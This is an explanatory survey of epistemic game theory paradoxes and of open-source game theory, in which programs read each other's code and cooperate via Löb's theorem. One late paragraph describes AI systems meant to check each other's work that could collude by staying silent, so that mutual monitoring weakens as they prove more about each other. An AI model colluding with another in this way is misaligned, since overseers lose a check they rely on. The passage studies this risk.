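If Ann thinks Bob will stop with probability p, her expected payoff is 0 if she stops at once, 2 − 3p if she stops later and 1 − 2p if she never stops. Never stopping is worse than stopping later unless p is 1, in which case both give her −1 and stopping at once is better. Never stopping is therefore not a best response for any p, so Ann does not do it in any state.

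Now suppose Ann stops later in some state. Bob has to give this some probability, and against it he gets 3 by stopping and 2 by going on. If she stops at once, he gets 0 either way. So he always stops, which means Ann loses 1 by going on, and stopping later is not rational for her. The only possibility left is that she stops at once in every state.

Bob then gets 0 whatever he does, so both of his strategies are rational. But Ann is rational only if p is at least 2/3. Every model that satisfies the two conditions therefore implies that Ann thinks Bob is at least twice as likely to stop as to go on. She might happen to believe this, but the game gives her no information about how Bob chooses when he is indifferent. Cubitt and Sugden call this the Proving Too Much Paradox.

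They argue that Ann, even if ideally rational, could not discover what to believe by working through the same proof. She would learn only a fact about models of this kind, namely what she must believe if both players already know a complete pair of lists. The proof gives her no reason to think that they do.

### The three-lane road

Some British roads once had a single middle lane that drivers in both directions could use for overtaking. Two drivers are approaching each other, and each has a slow vehicle ahead. In Cubitt and Sugden's game, a driver is equally happy to overtake successfully or stay in lane, and the only bad outcome is for both to pull out:

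| | Driver 2 stays in | Driver 2 pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stays in** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 pulls out** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If driver 1 thinks driver 2 will pull out with probability q, pulling out is worth 1 − q and staying in is worth 1. So pulling out is rational only if q is 0.

If pulling out is on driver 1's list of rational actions, driver 2 must give it some probability, so driver 2 never pulls out. If it is not on the list, driver 2 is sure that driver 1 will stay in, so pulling out is rational for driver 2. Every model of this game therefore has one driver who sometimes pulls out and another who never does, and either driver can have either role.

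The drivers' positions are identical, so they cannot work out which role is theirs from the game or from the assumption that both are rational. A rule giving priority to uphill traffic would settle it, but that is information from outside the game. The model implies that the drivers have information of this kind whenever their cautious rationality is common knowledge.

### Tom, Dick and Harry

Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. Each can eat in his room, which is always worth 1, or in the restaurant, which is worth 1 if the man he is avoiding isn't there and 0 if he is.

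Going out is rational for Tom only if he is sure that Dick will stay in. Under caution, he can be sure of this only if going out is not rational for Dick. The same holds for Dick with respect to Harry and for Harry with respect to Tom. Let t be 1 if going out is rational for Tom and 0 if it is not, and define d and h in the same way for Dick and Harry. Then

t = 1 − d, d = 1 − h, and h = 1 − t.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t = h, and the third then gives t = 1 − t. This would make t equal to 1/2, but it has to be 0 or 1. So no model of the hotel game satisfies both conditions.

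The road has the same structure with two players instead of three. Its equations, a = 1 − b and b = 1 − a, have two solutions in zeros and ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only symmetric solution is again 1/2. A longer ring of guests also has two solutions in zeros and ones if the number of guests is even, with guests who may go out alternating with guests who may not, but it has none if the number is odd.

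The game has a Nash equilibrium in which all three guests eat in their rooms. No guest can gain by going out, but none would lose by it either, so going out is also rational even though the equilibrium gives it no probability. To satisfy caution, an equilibrium has to give some probability to every action that is a best response to it, a property game theorists call quasi-strictness. Henk Norde published a proof in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, so the guests' problem can arise only with three or more players.

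Both puzzles depend on exact ties, but removing the tie in the hotel puzzle replaces the contradiction with the problem from the centipede game. Suppose a quiet restaurant meal is worth 1.1 instead of 1. Tom is then indifferent if he thinks Dick will go out with probability 1/11, and a model exists in which each guest believes exactly this about the man he is avoiding. No other kind of model exists, because if Tom is sure to stay in, or sure to go out, the chain again leads back to a contradiction. The guests must therefore all believe this exact probability, although nothing in their reasoning supports it.

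### Common knowledge as shared reasoning

David Lewis's 1969 account starts from reasons for belief instead of states of the world. Suppose a sign on the three-lane road gives priority to uphill traffic, and each driver can see the sign and can see that the other will see it too. Each driver has reason to believe that the sign is there. The sign's position also gives each driver reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this. The sign indicates to both that the uphill driver may pull out.

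If the drivers also have reason to think that they draw the same kinds of inference, each can derive further reasons for belief. The downhill driver has reason to believe that the uphill driver may pull out, and reason to believe that the uphill driver has reason to believe this, and so on. Neither has to hold infinitely many beliefs, because the account only describes what they could work out.

In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), Cubitt and Sugden reconstructed Lewis's theory and argued that game theorists had overlooked this part of it. Because the theory describes the reasoning, it can explain how common knowledge comes about, an explanation that later accounts leave out.

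Their 2014 paper turns the idea into a formal system containing common reason, a body of reasoning that every player accepts and attributes to the others. Cubitt and Sugden compare it to a sub-routine that each player can run separately. Common reason starts from rules that specify which actions are permissible for a player, given what it can predict about the others. It also contains ordinary logic and one principle for making predictions. If a player has reason to believe that an action is permissible for it, the others may infer that it might take that action. If it has reason to believe that the action is impermissible, they may infer that it won't.

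Common knowledge of rationality is then whatever follows from these premises. The sorting procedure tracks the derivations, and an action stays undecided if they don't settle whether it is rationally permissible. Cubitt and Sugden prove that the system is consistent for every finite game and every coherent standard of rationality. Adding caution and independence to Aumann's model can make it inconsistent, as the hotel example shows.

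### The road and the hotel again

At the first stage on the road, staying in is permissible for both drivers, because it always yields 1 and nothing yields more. Pulling out is best only for a driver who is certain that the other will stay in. Since that is only one of many allowable beliefs, pulling out is undecided.

At the second stage, each driver must assign some positive probability to the other staying in. The probability that the other pulls out can still be anything below 1, including zero, so pulling out remains undecided and the procedure halts. Both drivers get the same verdicts, as they should.

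The hotel case resolves the same way. Staying in is permissible for all three guests, and going out is undecided. The contradiction required going out to be either rational or not rational for each guest, and the next guest to know which. In common reason, Tom can conclude that going out is permissible only after showing that Dick won't go out, and that it is impermissible only after showing that Dick might. He can show neither, so the reasoning that led to the contradiction never starts. The verdict "undecided" replaces the 1/2 that the equations needed.

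Adding premises would not help the guests decide. If common reason showed that Tom may go out, it would follow that Harry may not, then that Dick may, and then that Tom may not. If it showed that Tom may not go out, the same steps would lead to the conclusion that he may. As Cubitt and Sugden point out, any consistent extension of common reason therefore leaves going out undecided for all three.

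The drivers are better off than the hotel guests because an extra premise, such as the uphill rule, is consistent with everything else. That rule makes pulling out permissible for one driver and impermissible for the other. A convention about what is rational can help two cautious players in this position, but it can't help three.

In the centipede game, the procedure first classifies never stopping as impermissible for Ann. Stopping is then permissible for Bob, since it is at least as good as going on against both of her remaining strategies. Everything else is undecided. If p is the probability that Bob stops, Ann does best to stop at once when p is at least 2/3 and to stop later when it is at most 2/3, but she can't tell which side of 2/3 it falls on.

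### Repairing the standard model

A defender of the standard model can adopt Aumann's suggestion that the players' information is best thought of as coming from outside. Each model of the road then describes drivers who happen to know who has priority, which is not odd. On this reading, the hotel example shows only that no such information could satisfy three cautious guests, and the defender could blame the standard of caution. Cubitt and Sugden think that would be arbitrary, because the standard seems coherent in itself and their own framework can represent it.

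Others change how the model represents beliefs. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced common knowledge with something slightly weaker in 1989, and Adam Brandenburger and colleagues later used the lexicographic beliefs described earlier. Cubitt and Sugden accept that such changes avoid some of the paradoxes, but object that the models still leave out the players' reasoning.

Asheim and Dufwenberg (1996), in *Admissibility and Common Knowledge*, combine lexicographic beliefs with a model in which a state assigns each player a set of strategies instead of a single one. They suggest thinking of the set as advice from a private analyst, who recommends every strategy that is a best choice under some suitable belief. A player treats any strategy outside a co-player's set as infinitely less likely than any strategy inside it, but may be unsure which set the co-player has. They call a set fully permissible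 if it is consistent with common knowledge of all this, and they show that every finite game has such sets.

This approach settles both the driver and hotel examples, with everyone staying in. Going out is never better than staying in and is sometimes worse, so even an infinitely small chance of meeting someone breaks the tie. Nobody loses by staying in, since it already gives the highest payoff available.

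The approach gives a less definite answer in games like the small centipede. In an example from Asheim and Dufwenberg, player 1 can take one dollar or leave it. If player 1 leaves it, player 2 can take two dollars or leave them. If player 2 leaves them, player 1 can take three dollars or give them to player 2. Player 1's set of strategies contains only "take the dollar at once" if player 1 is at least 2/3 sure that player 2's set contains only "take". Otherwise it also contains "wait, then take the three dollars". Both of these possible sets for player 1 are fully permissible. Unlike the standard model, Asheim and Dufwenberg's model doesn't specify how confident player 1 should be, so both strategies remain available.

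Asheim and Dufwenberg also consider a version with ordinary probabilities, in which states still assign sets. In the hotel example, each guest's set can be either "stay in" or "stay in or go out". A guest has the larger set if he is certain that the man he is avoiding has the smaller one. No contradiction follows, because Tom can be certain of this and be wrong. Letting Tom be unsure or mistaken about what is rational for Dick is therefore enough to solve the problem, without infinitely small probabilities. Asheim and Dufwenberg prefer the lexicographic version because the version with ordinary probabilities lets players take risks that cannot benefit them, such as going to the restaurant.

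### Do undecided verdicts predict too little?

Cubitt and Sugden's procedure can leave a driver's action undecided, which may disappoint an economist who wants to know what the drivers will do. They prove two theorems comparing their procedure with the standard approach under the same standard of caution. If the procedure classifies an action, every standard model of the game classifies it the same way. If it classifies every action, standard models of the game exist, and they all contain exactly the permissible actions. The approaches differ only where the procedure leaves an action undecided, and there the standard model needs premises beyond common knowledge of rationality to classify it.

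Such a premise is easy to find for these games. Suppose it is also common knowledge that players take a permissible action whenever they have one. Bob then stops in the centipede game, so Ann should stop at once. Both drivers stay in lane, and all three guests eat in their rooms. But this premise specifies how players break ties, and under caution nobody else knows that. Tom could be sure of having the restaurant to himself, so going out would be as good for him as staying in, yet the others would assign zero probability to his going out.

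Without such a premise, staying in is still permissible for the drivers and the guests. Ann has no permissible strategy in the centipede game, so her choice depends on her fallback rule. If she assumes the worst, she stops at once, because she could lose 1 by going on. If she uses the midpoint of her range for p, which is 1/2, stopping later is worth 0.5, so she goes on. If Bob then stops because he knows that stopping is permissible, she loses 1.

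### Equilibrium without knowing that others are rational

In their July 2026 paper, Brandl and Brandt give two conditions for equilibrium play in zero-sum games, neither of which requires players to know that their opponents are rational. Both apply to a rule that picks out the plausible actions in a game and in every smaller game made by removing some actions. The first condition is that a single belief must justify all of a player's plausible actions. The second, which they call inheritance, is that these actions must stay plausible when the players discard some or all of the implausible ones.

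To see what inheritance rules out, consider a zero-sum game in which Bob pays Ann the following amounts:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 1 | 2 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 4 | −2 |

Suppose the rule is that players treat all of their opponent's actions as equally likely. Ann then picks *top*, which is worth 1.5 on average, over *bottom*, which is worth 1. Bob picks *right*, which has an average payoff of 0. But he picks it only because Ann might play *bottom*, which is implausible under the rule. If we remove *bottom*, Bob prefers *left*, where he loses 1 instead of 2, so the rule violates inheritance.

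Brandl and Brandt show that inheritance can replace common knowledge of rationality. Suppose we require only that each plausible action be a best response to some belief, which may differ between actions. The plausible actions must then survive one round of deleting strictly dominated actions. By inheritance, they are still plausible in the game that remains, so they must also survive every later round. This gives the same prediction as common knowledge of rationality. Requiring a single belief for all of a player's plausible actions narrows the prediction to equilibrium.

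The narrower prediction can exclude actions that the sorting procedure leaves undecided. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, and Ann can also choose a gamble that gives her 2 if Bob shows heads and −3 if he shows tails. The gamble is her best choice if she thinks heads is more than 2/3 likely, so the procedure leaves it undecided, as it does every other action. In equilibrium Bob shows each face half the time, and the gamble gives Ann −0.5 on average. Brandl and Brandt's conditions exclude it, although they don't determine how often Ann should choose heads or tails.

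Outside zero-sum games, the conditions may be impossible to satisfy. Brandl and Brandt give this example, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

If row 4 is removed, row 3 always beats row 2 for Ann. Column 1 is then Bob's best choice in both remaining rows, and Ann responds with row 1. If row 3 is removed instead, row 4 always beats row 1 for Ann. Bob's best choice is then column 2, and Ann responds with row 2.

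If rows 3 and 4 are both removed, columns 1 and 2 must both be plausible in the remaining game by inheritance, since each was plausible in one of the larger games. They must therefore both be best responses to a single belief. They are equally good for Bob only if he thinks row 1 has a probability of 0.4. Each is then worth 1.2, but column 3 is worth 1.4. So no rule satisfies both conditions, even though the full game has just one Nash equilibrium. The failure persists under small changes to the payoffs, so unlike the contradiction in the hotel, it does not depend on ties.

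These results don't cover the case of the three hotel guests. In a two-player game, a belief about the opponent has the same form as a mixed strategy, so a pair of beliefs that justify each other is an equilibrium. With three players, Tom and Dick may hold different beliefs about Harry, or a player may think the other two players' choices are correlated. Brandl and Brandt note that extending the results to more players would require further assumptions to rule out these possibilities.

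The new assumption may also not be much weaker for an agent facing a stranger. The players don't need to know that their opponents are rational, but on Brandl and Brandt's interpretation they do need a mutual understanding that inheritance holds. An agent facing a stranger may have no better evidence of this understanding than of the stranger's rationality.

### Knowing a co-player's strategy

The drivers don't know each other's policies. If driver 2 knows that driver 1 always stays in when the two options are equally good, driver 2 can safely pull out. In the hotel, if Tom and Harry know that Dick always eats in his room, Tom can go out. Harry will then stay in if he knows that Tom may go out.

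In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) developed a logic for such situations. In most earlier logics, either agents know nothing about each other's strategies or all strategies are common knowledge. Theirs specifies exactly who knows what. The sequence *ba* means that agent b knows agent a's strategy, *aba* means that a knows that b knows it, and so on.

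They illustrate the difference with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Players build stacks of cards in ascending order. In a simplified version, player a sees that player b holds a 1 and player c holds a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, but it would be more efficient to tell c about the 2 and let b infer that b holds the 1, so that one hint gets both cards played.

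Suppose a's strategy is to hint to c if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that it has none. When a hints to c, b can infer that it holds a 1, but only if b knows this strategy. For the hint to be safe from a's point of view, a must also know that b knows the strategy. Otherwise a can't be sure that b will draw the inference, even when b would.

In some tasks, no finite number of layers of knowledge is enough. Two agents start with the values 0 and 1 and have to agree on one of them, and their choice must become common knowledge. Agent a picks the lower value but does not announce it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if a's strategy is common knowledge, but not if even one layer of knowledge about the strategy is missing.

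They also show that a computer can always check whether a statement in this logic holds in a given situation if the statement does not involve common knowledge. A statement with k nested claims about what agents know depends only on sequences of up to k + 2 agents, so there are finitely many cases to check. Common knowledge involves sequences of every length, and it is not yet known whether a computer can always check statements about it.

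## Programs that cooperate only if they can prove the other will

A program can learn another program's policy by reading its source code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such games open-source game theory. They think it could also apply to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

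A program in such a game doesn't need to assume that its co-player is rational, because the co-player's code determines what it will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that assumption would even hinder cooperation, since it implies that both players defect. The players who submit the programs may still be rational, but they choose between programs instead of actions.

### Program equilibrium and exact copies

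Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium. So do two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. The dominance argument for defecting fails because a player who changes its program also changes what CliqueBot does.

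CliqueBot is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea behind it to earlier papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. They warn that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would then have to do all the reasoning in advance.

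### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its co-player will cooperate with it. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement about numbers, and these axioms can be used to reason about it.

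FairBot may search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch and colleagues define two programs that only consider proofs of up to k characters. DupocBot stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and is a version of FairBot with a limit:

```
DupocBot(k):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one proves "the co-player cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
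        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

CupodBot stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CupodBot(k):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one proves "the co-player defects against CupodBot(k)":
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate
```

There are three possibilities for what a program can prove about its co-player within the limit:

| Provable within k characters | DupocBot | CupodBot |
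|---|---|---|
| The co-player cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| The co-player defects | defects | defects |
| Neither | defects | cooperates |

The programs differ only in the last row, where each plays its fallback action. This row corresponds to the "undecided" verdict in Cubitt and Sugden's procedure, except that here the co-player's action is what is undecided. Each program searches for only one of the two proofs. DupocBot, for example, doesn't search for a proof that its co-player defects, because it would defect with or without one.

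The limit on proof length matters even against very simple programs. Suppose CupodBot faces DefectBot, a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues point out that no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, so CupodBot(10) cooperates by default and earns 0. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for CupodBot to find the proof, so it defects and earns 1.

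If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. One might therefore expect two CupodBots to cooperate more easily than two DupocBots.

### Löb's theorem

When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that such a proof would have to go on forever, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and after five minutes of discussion, about 95 percent answered that both would defect.

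It is wrong. If k is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, and to any statement X:

> If the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X.

Löb's theorem implies that a sound proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can also prove X. For example, a system that could prove this implication for "1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

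Löb's theorem is useful when a proof of a statement would make the statement true. Let X be "both DupocBots cooperate". If X has a short enough proof, each DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so X is true. This implication follows from the bots' code and can be proved in the proof system, so by Löb's theorem, X has a proof.

The proof avoids the infinite regress by using a statement that refers to itself:

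1. Construct a statement Y that is equivalent to "if Y has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Gödel's methods make this kind of self-reference possible.
2. Suppose Y has a proof. The system can then prove "if Y has a proof, then both programs cooperate". It can also check the proof of Y, and so prove that Y has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. By the programs' code, a proof that both cooperate makes both cooperate. So if Y has a proof, both programs cooperate.
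4. Step 3 is equivalent to Y, so Y now has a proof.
5. By step 3 again, both programs cooperate.

The same argument works for CupodBots if X is "both CupodBots defect". A proof of X would make both of them defect, so the proof exists, and they defect.

The same reasoning can't lead two DupocBots to mutual defection, because each defects when it finds no proof that the other will cooperate. A proof that both defect rules out a proof that both cooperate only if the proof system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

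Two different programs can also cooperate this way. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first". If both programs work like FairBot, a proof of A makes B true and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even if the programs are written in different programming languages, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would defect.

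No program can defect against a DupocBot that cooperates with it, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers two such programs that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so each program would seem to earn 5 instead of 3 by printing "defect" once it has found its proof. But if a program would defect at the last moment, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the other program would not cooperate with it.

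### Proofs of limited length

The argument so far has ignored the limit k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for it. Let X(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k, that if X(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then X(k) is true. Then, under some conditions on how efficient the proof system is, X(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

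These proofs fit within the limit because a single general proof covers every k above the threshold. Suppose this proof has N characters. Applying it to a particular k requires writing down k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. Critch puts the total length at about 2N + log₂ k characters, plus a constant. For a k of one billion, log₂ k is about 30. The limit therefore grows much faster than the proof and eventually exceeds it.

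Critch also proved that programs need not be copies of each other to cooperate. Two different programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each one's limit on proof length is large enough and includes an allowance for the length of the other's code.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Löb's theorem does not settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates only if its proof search fails, and DupocBot defects only if its proof search fails. For its own search to succeed, each program would therefore have to prove that the other's search fails.

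Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, since it never cooperates with a defector. This argument is incomplete because both programs use the same proof checker, and an exact mirror image would also swap "cooperate" and "defect" inside the checker. If the checker represents cooperating as 0 and defecting as 1, for example, a statement and its mirror image may need proofs of different lengths.

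Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues closed this gap in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) by defining a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts the same.

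Swapping the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length. The logical steps don't depend on which symbol appears, and the axioms of arithmetic contain neither. The axiom about the actions becomes its swapped version, which is also an axiom of the system.

The swap must also apply to the programs that a statement mentions. It would leave an ordinary code number for DupocBot unchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols. Swapping those symbols turns the expression for DupocBot into the one for CupodBot.

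DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The mirror image of that statement is that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot tries to prove. If both programs have the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, the opposite of what they had proved. This is impossible in a sound system, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects by default and earns 5, while CupodBot cooperates by default and earns 0.

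This holds for every k, but only in a system with this symmetry and only if the limits are equal. If CupodBot's limit is vastly larger than DupocBot's, DupocBot can no longer exploit it. If DupocBot finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, CupodBot can check every step of the failed search, prove that DupocBot defects, and defect as well.

### Failing to find a proof and proving that there is none

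When the limits are equal, CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot finds no proof that it does. Failing to find a proof of a statement is different from proving that the statement is false, or that it has no proof of at most k characters. One can always prove that a particular search fails by checking every candidate, but the proof may take far more than k characters.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of what a program will do cannot always fit within the length limit. Their example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound system the search must fail, because success would make the program cooperate and the proof false. The program therefore defects, but this has no proof of at most k characters, since the search would have found it.

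This limitation affects ordinary matches too. Suppose DupocBot plays against a program that searches for a proof that its co-player is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and the program cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove within k characters that a search of up to k characters fails. This is hard even though the statement being searched for is plainly false. A contradiction would prove any statement, so showing that a false statement has no short proof requires showing that the proof system contains no short contradiction.

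Logicians know that any proof that the system has no contradiction derivable in n symbols or fewer must itself have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0, but not whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot's proof fits within its length limit, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

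The problem also affects a program that Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although FairBot could safely defect and earn 5. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which cooperates in the sense that it could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. Few people with a cold would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

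Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its co-player cooperates with it and that its co-player defects against DefectBot. If the co-player is a FairBot, the second proof has to show that FairBot can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, so for the second proof PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limit on proof length. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on whether such a proof fits within the limit.

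### Checking the results by computer

Arguments about proofs that refer to themselves are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. To trust the results, a reader has to trust Lean, an existing library of formal logic, and ten definitions of what counts as a program, a proof and an outcome. Lean checks proofs of what the programs would do. It doesn't run them, because their searches would take far too long.

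About 96,000 of the lines concern a single step in the limited version of Löb's theorem, where the system must be able to check its own proofs without using too many symbols. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of such a check grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

They also found an error in the 2022 paper. It describes a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my co-player defects", and states that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, if the limit is large enough, the program defects against everyone, as DefectBot does, even if its designer meant it to defect only in self-defence. A proof of the statement would make the program defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, so the statement would be true whatever the co-player does.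 Because a proof would make the statement true in this way, Löb's theorem guarantees that the program finds one.

### What the programs need from each other

These results assume that each program sees the code that the other will run. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange as one of the most artificial features of their setup. The code must also be simple enough to analyse. DupocBot defects against a program whose code is too complex for a short proof that it will cooperate, even if that program would have cooperated. Programs with only partial information about each other need other methods, and language models that write and read such code may too.

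Nobody has computed how long the proofs need to be. The theorems show that the programs cooperate once the limit on proof length is large enough, but not whether that limit is a thousand characters or a trillion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by finding the smallest limit at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

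Even a short proof can take too long to find. The search in Critch and colleagues' code goes through all strings of printable characters in order. With 100 such characters, there are 10^100 strings of length 50. They say a program can instead try the most promising proofs first. If its first attempt is the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, it finishes in a fraction of a second. But its designers must then anticipate what kind of program it will meet, and the more the programs may differ, the longer the search takes.

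The programs do not need to use the same proof system. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough if both systems include a common core in which Löb's argument works. Even two systems that contradict each other can meet this condition. One of their examples is a FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It cooperates with FairBots that use ordinary systems, but its unsound proof system leaves it open to exploitation. When it meets a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it can prove that this program cooperates, so it cooperates too, but the other program defects.

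A program can cooperate without being certain that its co-player will. Critch and colleagues describe a program that tries to prove that its co-player cooperates with probability at least q and, if it succeeds, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least 0.5 and a large enough limit on the proof search, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9. The program still needs a proof about that probability. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before it has any proof. One method, logical induction, assigns prices to unproved statements as if they were stocks. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could then act on the price of "my co-player cooperates" while it continues to search for a proof.

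### Choosing the fallback action

DupocBot and CupodBot differ only in what they do when they can prove nothing, but this affects what they can prove. When a program plays against a copy of itself, a proof can trigger only the action that is not its fallback. If the limit is long enough, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so two copies end up doing the opposite of their fallback action. The payoffs, with the first program's listed first, are:

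| Match | Limit too short for any proof | Limit long enough |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against DupocBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| DupocBot against CupodBot | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot against CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

With a short limit, each program always takes its fallback action, so choosing between DupocBot and CupodBot is the same as choosing between defecting and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a long limit, DupocBot is the better choice whatever the other player submits. It earns 3 against DupocBot, where CupodBot would earn 0, and 5 against CupodBot, where CupodBot would earn 1.

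The case for defecting as a fallback therefore depends on the agents being able to find proofs. Two DupocBots that can't analyse each other earn 1 each, while two equally limited CupodBots earn 3 each. Critch and colleagues warn that if an institution cooperates by default, but would stop if it became confident that the other side will defect, disclosing its inner workings may lead both sides to stop cooperating. They suggest that, before disclosing anything, it should adopt a policy of cooperating once it can confirm that the other side will.

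Duclaux and colleagues also tested the fallbacks by simulating populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, in which programs that earn more become more common. The payoffs differed slightly from those above but had the same order. From each of 1,000 random starting points, the population ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot surviving and CupodBot dying out. For two pairings whose outcomes remain unsettled, the simulations assumed that the necessary proofs do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

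Choosing a fallback is harder with more than two actions. Critch and colleagues add a third action, encroaching, which is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. A natural program would cooperate if it could prove that both will cooperate, defect if it could prove that both will defect, and otherwise encroach. They left open how to build such a program that works with a limit on proof length. The program defects only after its search for a proof of cooperation has failed, so any proof that it defects must include a proof that the search failed.

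Users also don't always want the programs to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. If both systems followed DupocBot's strategy, each would report the other unless it could prove that the other would stay silent. The systems would therefore become less useful as checks as they became able to prove more about each other.

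## Programs that simulate each other or hold only a belief about each other

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its co-player will, and few real programs are simple enough for such a proof. A program that has its co-player's code can instead run it. This works even if the co-player is a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out. The difficulty is that the co-player may be trying to run the first program's code too.

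### Why mutual simulation never finishes

Suppose a program runs its co-player's code, with itself as the code's opponent, and copies the resulting action. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. When it plays against a copy of itself, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation needs the result of the one inside it before it can return an action, so neither program ever acts.

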